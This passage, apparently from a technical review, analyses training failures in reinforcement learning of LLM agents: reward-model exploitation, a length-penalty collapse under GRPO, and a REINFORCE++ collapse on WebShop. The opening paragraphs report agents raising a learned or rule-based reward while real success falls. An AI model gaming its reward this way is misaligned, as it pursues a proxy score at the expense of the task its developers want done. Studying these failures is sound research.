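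Agents can exploit a learned score without padding. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) used 10,000 attempts to train a reward model that predicts how good each action is, then trained the agent to prefer actions with high predictions. The predicted reward kept rising on validation tasks, while real success peaked and then fell. Several reward models trained on different parts of the data all showed the same rise, so comparing them did not reveal the problem. The agent probably moved towards actions that the reward models overrated, as a robot can with a learned potential.

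Even a reward computed by a simple rule can stay level while the agent's answers get worse. Verma trained a search agent with a reward for word overlap between its answer and the correct one. The reward held at 0.50 while the proportion of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Length penalties that lower the reward too

Length penalties can cause a different kind of collapse. Developers use them to stop models writing thousands of unnecessary tokens. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a maths model with 1.7 billion parameters on several such rewards, using groups of 16. In their main comparison, a correct answer of length ℓ earned

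1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L),

where L is 8,192 tokens. A weight β applied a separate length term to wrong answers. Before training, the model's accuracy was 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| β | Accuracy at step 600 | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, one run | 88.0% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another run | 80.6% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 901 |
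| 0.05 | 83.8% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 87.6% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Reward exploitation doesn't explain this well. If the test results roughly match performance in training, the average reward was about 0.97 before training, 1.03 after the stable run and 0.76 after the collapsed run with β = 0. The collapsed model lost far more reward from wrong answers than it gained from short ones.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the length penalty on wrong answers. When all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. All eight of their methods with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six others. The association is strong, but some details don't fit the explanation.

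Their formula for wrong answers, −β(1 − ℓ/L), penalises short ones more than long ones, whereas the explanation assumes the reverse. If they trained with the formula as printed, the penalty would have counteracted the shortening. That would fit the table, where runs with larger β collapsed later, although with one run for each value the order could be chance. Training with another of their rewards, which does penalise long wrong answers, ended with 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

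Their further claim that the advantages can grow without limit as the lengths become similar is wrong, because no standardised score in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9. The advantages can still cause trouble, because GRPO keeps scaling the differences in length up to full size, however small they become.

The same thing happens when all 16 answers are correct, which may be why one of the runs with β = 0 collapsed. The bonus favours shorter answers until they are too short to contain the necessary reasoning. The price in the auction had a similar effect, pushing bids down until the agent stopped winning. On this account, the reward rises as the policy approaches the point of failure, and the learner's rescaling keeps pushing the policy towards it. A researcher could separate these causes by training on the same rewards without dividing by the standard deviation.

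Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, gives the bonus only to correct answers and weakens it when accuracy drops. It kept accuracy at 88.4% with 2,134 tokens. Its bonus also starts at a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.3, so a run with a small, constant bonus would show whether the adjustments are necessary.

### A collapse with no clear cause

The training reward also fell to zero when Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, trained agents on WebShop with REINFORCE++. This algorithm has no critic and adds a penalty at each token for drifting from the original model. The agent's WebShop score fell from 0.327 to zero by step 80. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the score peaked at 0.175 at step 40 and had fallen to 0.035 by step 101. With the same starting model, GRPO did not collapse on either task, and its final success rate on WebShop was 68.9%.

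Shan and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient variance, which they say grows exponentially with episode length because early tokens accumulate the rewards of all later ones. Their setting makes exponential growth unlikely. With γ = 1 and a single task reward at the end, every token has the same task return, however long the episode is. The drift penalties add up, but if they vary independently, the variance of their sum grows only linearly with the number of tokens.

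Noise could still be the cause. REINFORCE++ normalises advantages across a whole batch, so an attempt at a hard task can get a low advantage just because other tasks in the batch are easier. GRPO avoids this by comparing attempts at the same task. The drift penalty could also be the cause, since it is the only difference between attempts once they all fail. Shan and colleagues did not run REINFORCE++ with group normalisation or without the penalty, either of which would have helped isolate the cause.

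The sparse reward explains more clearly why recovery would be difficult. Once every attempt fails, the task reward gives no information about how to succeed again. Partial credit might have preserved some signal, but the experiments did not include a REINFORCE++ run with a shaped task reward.
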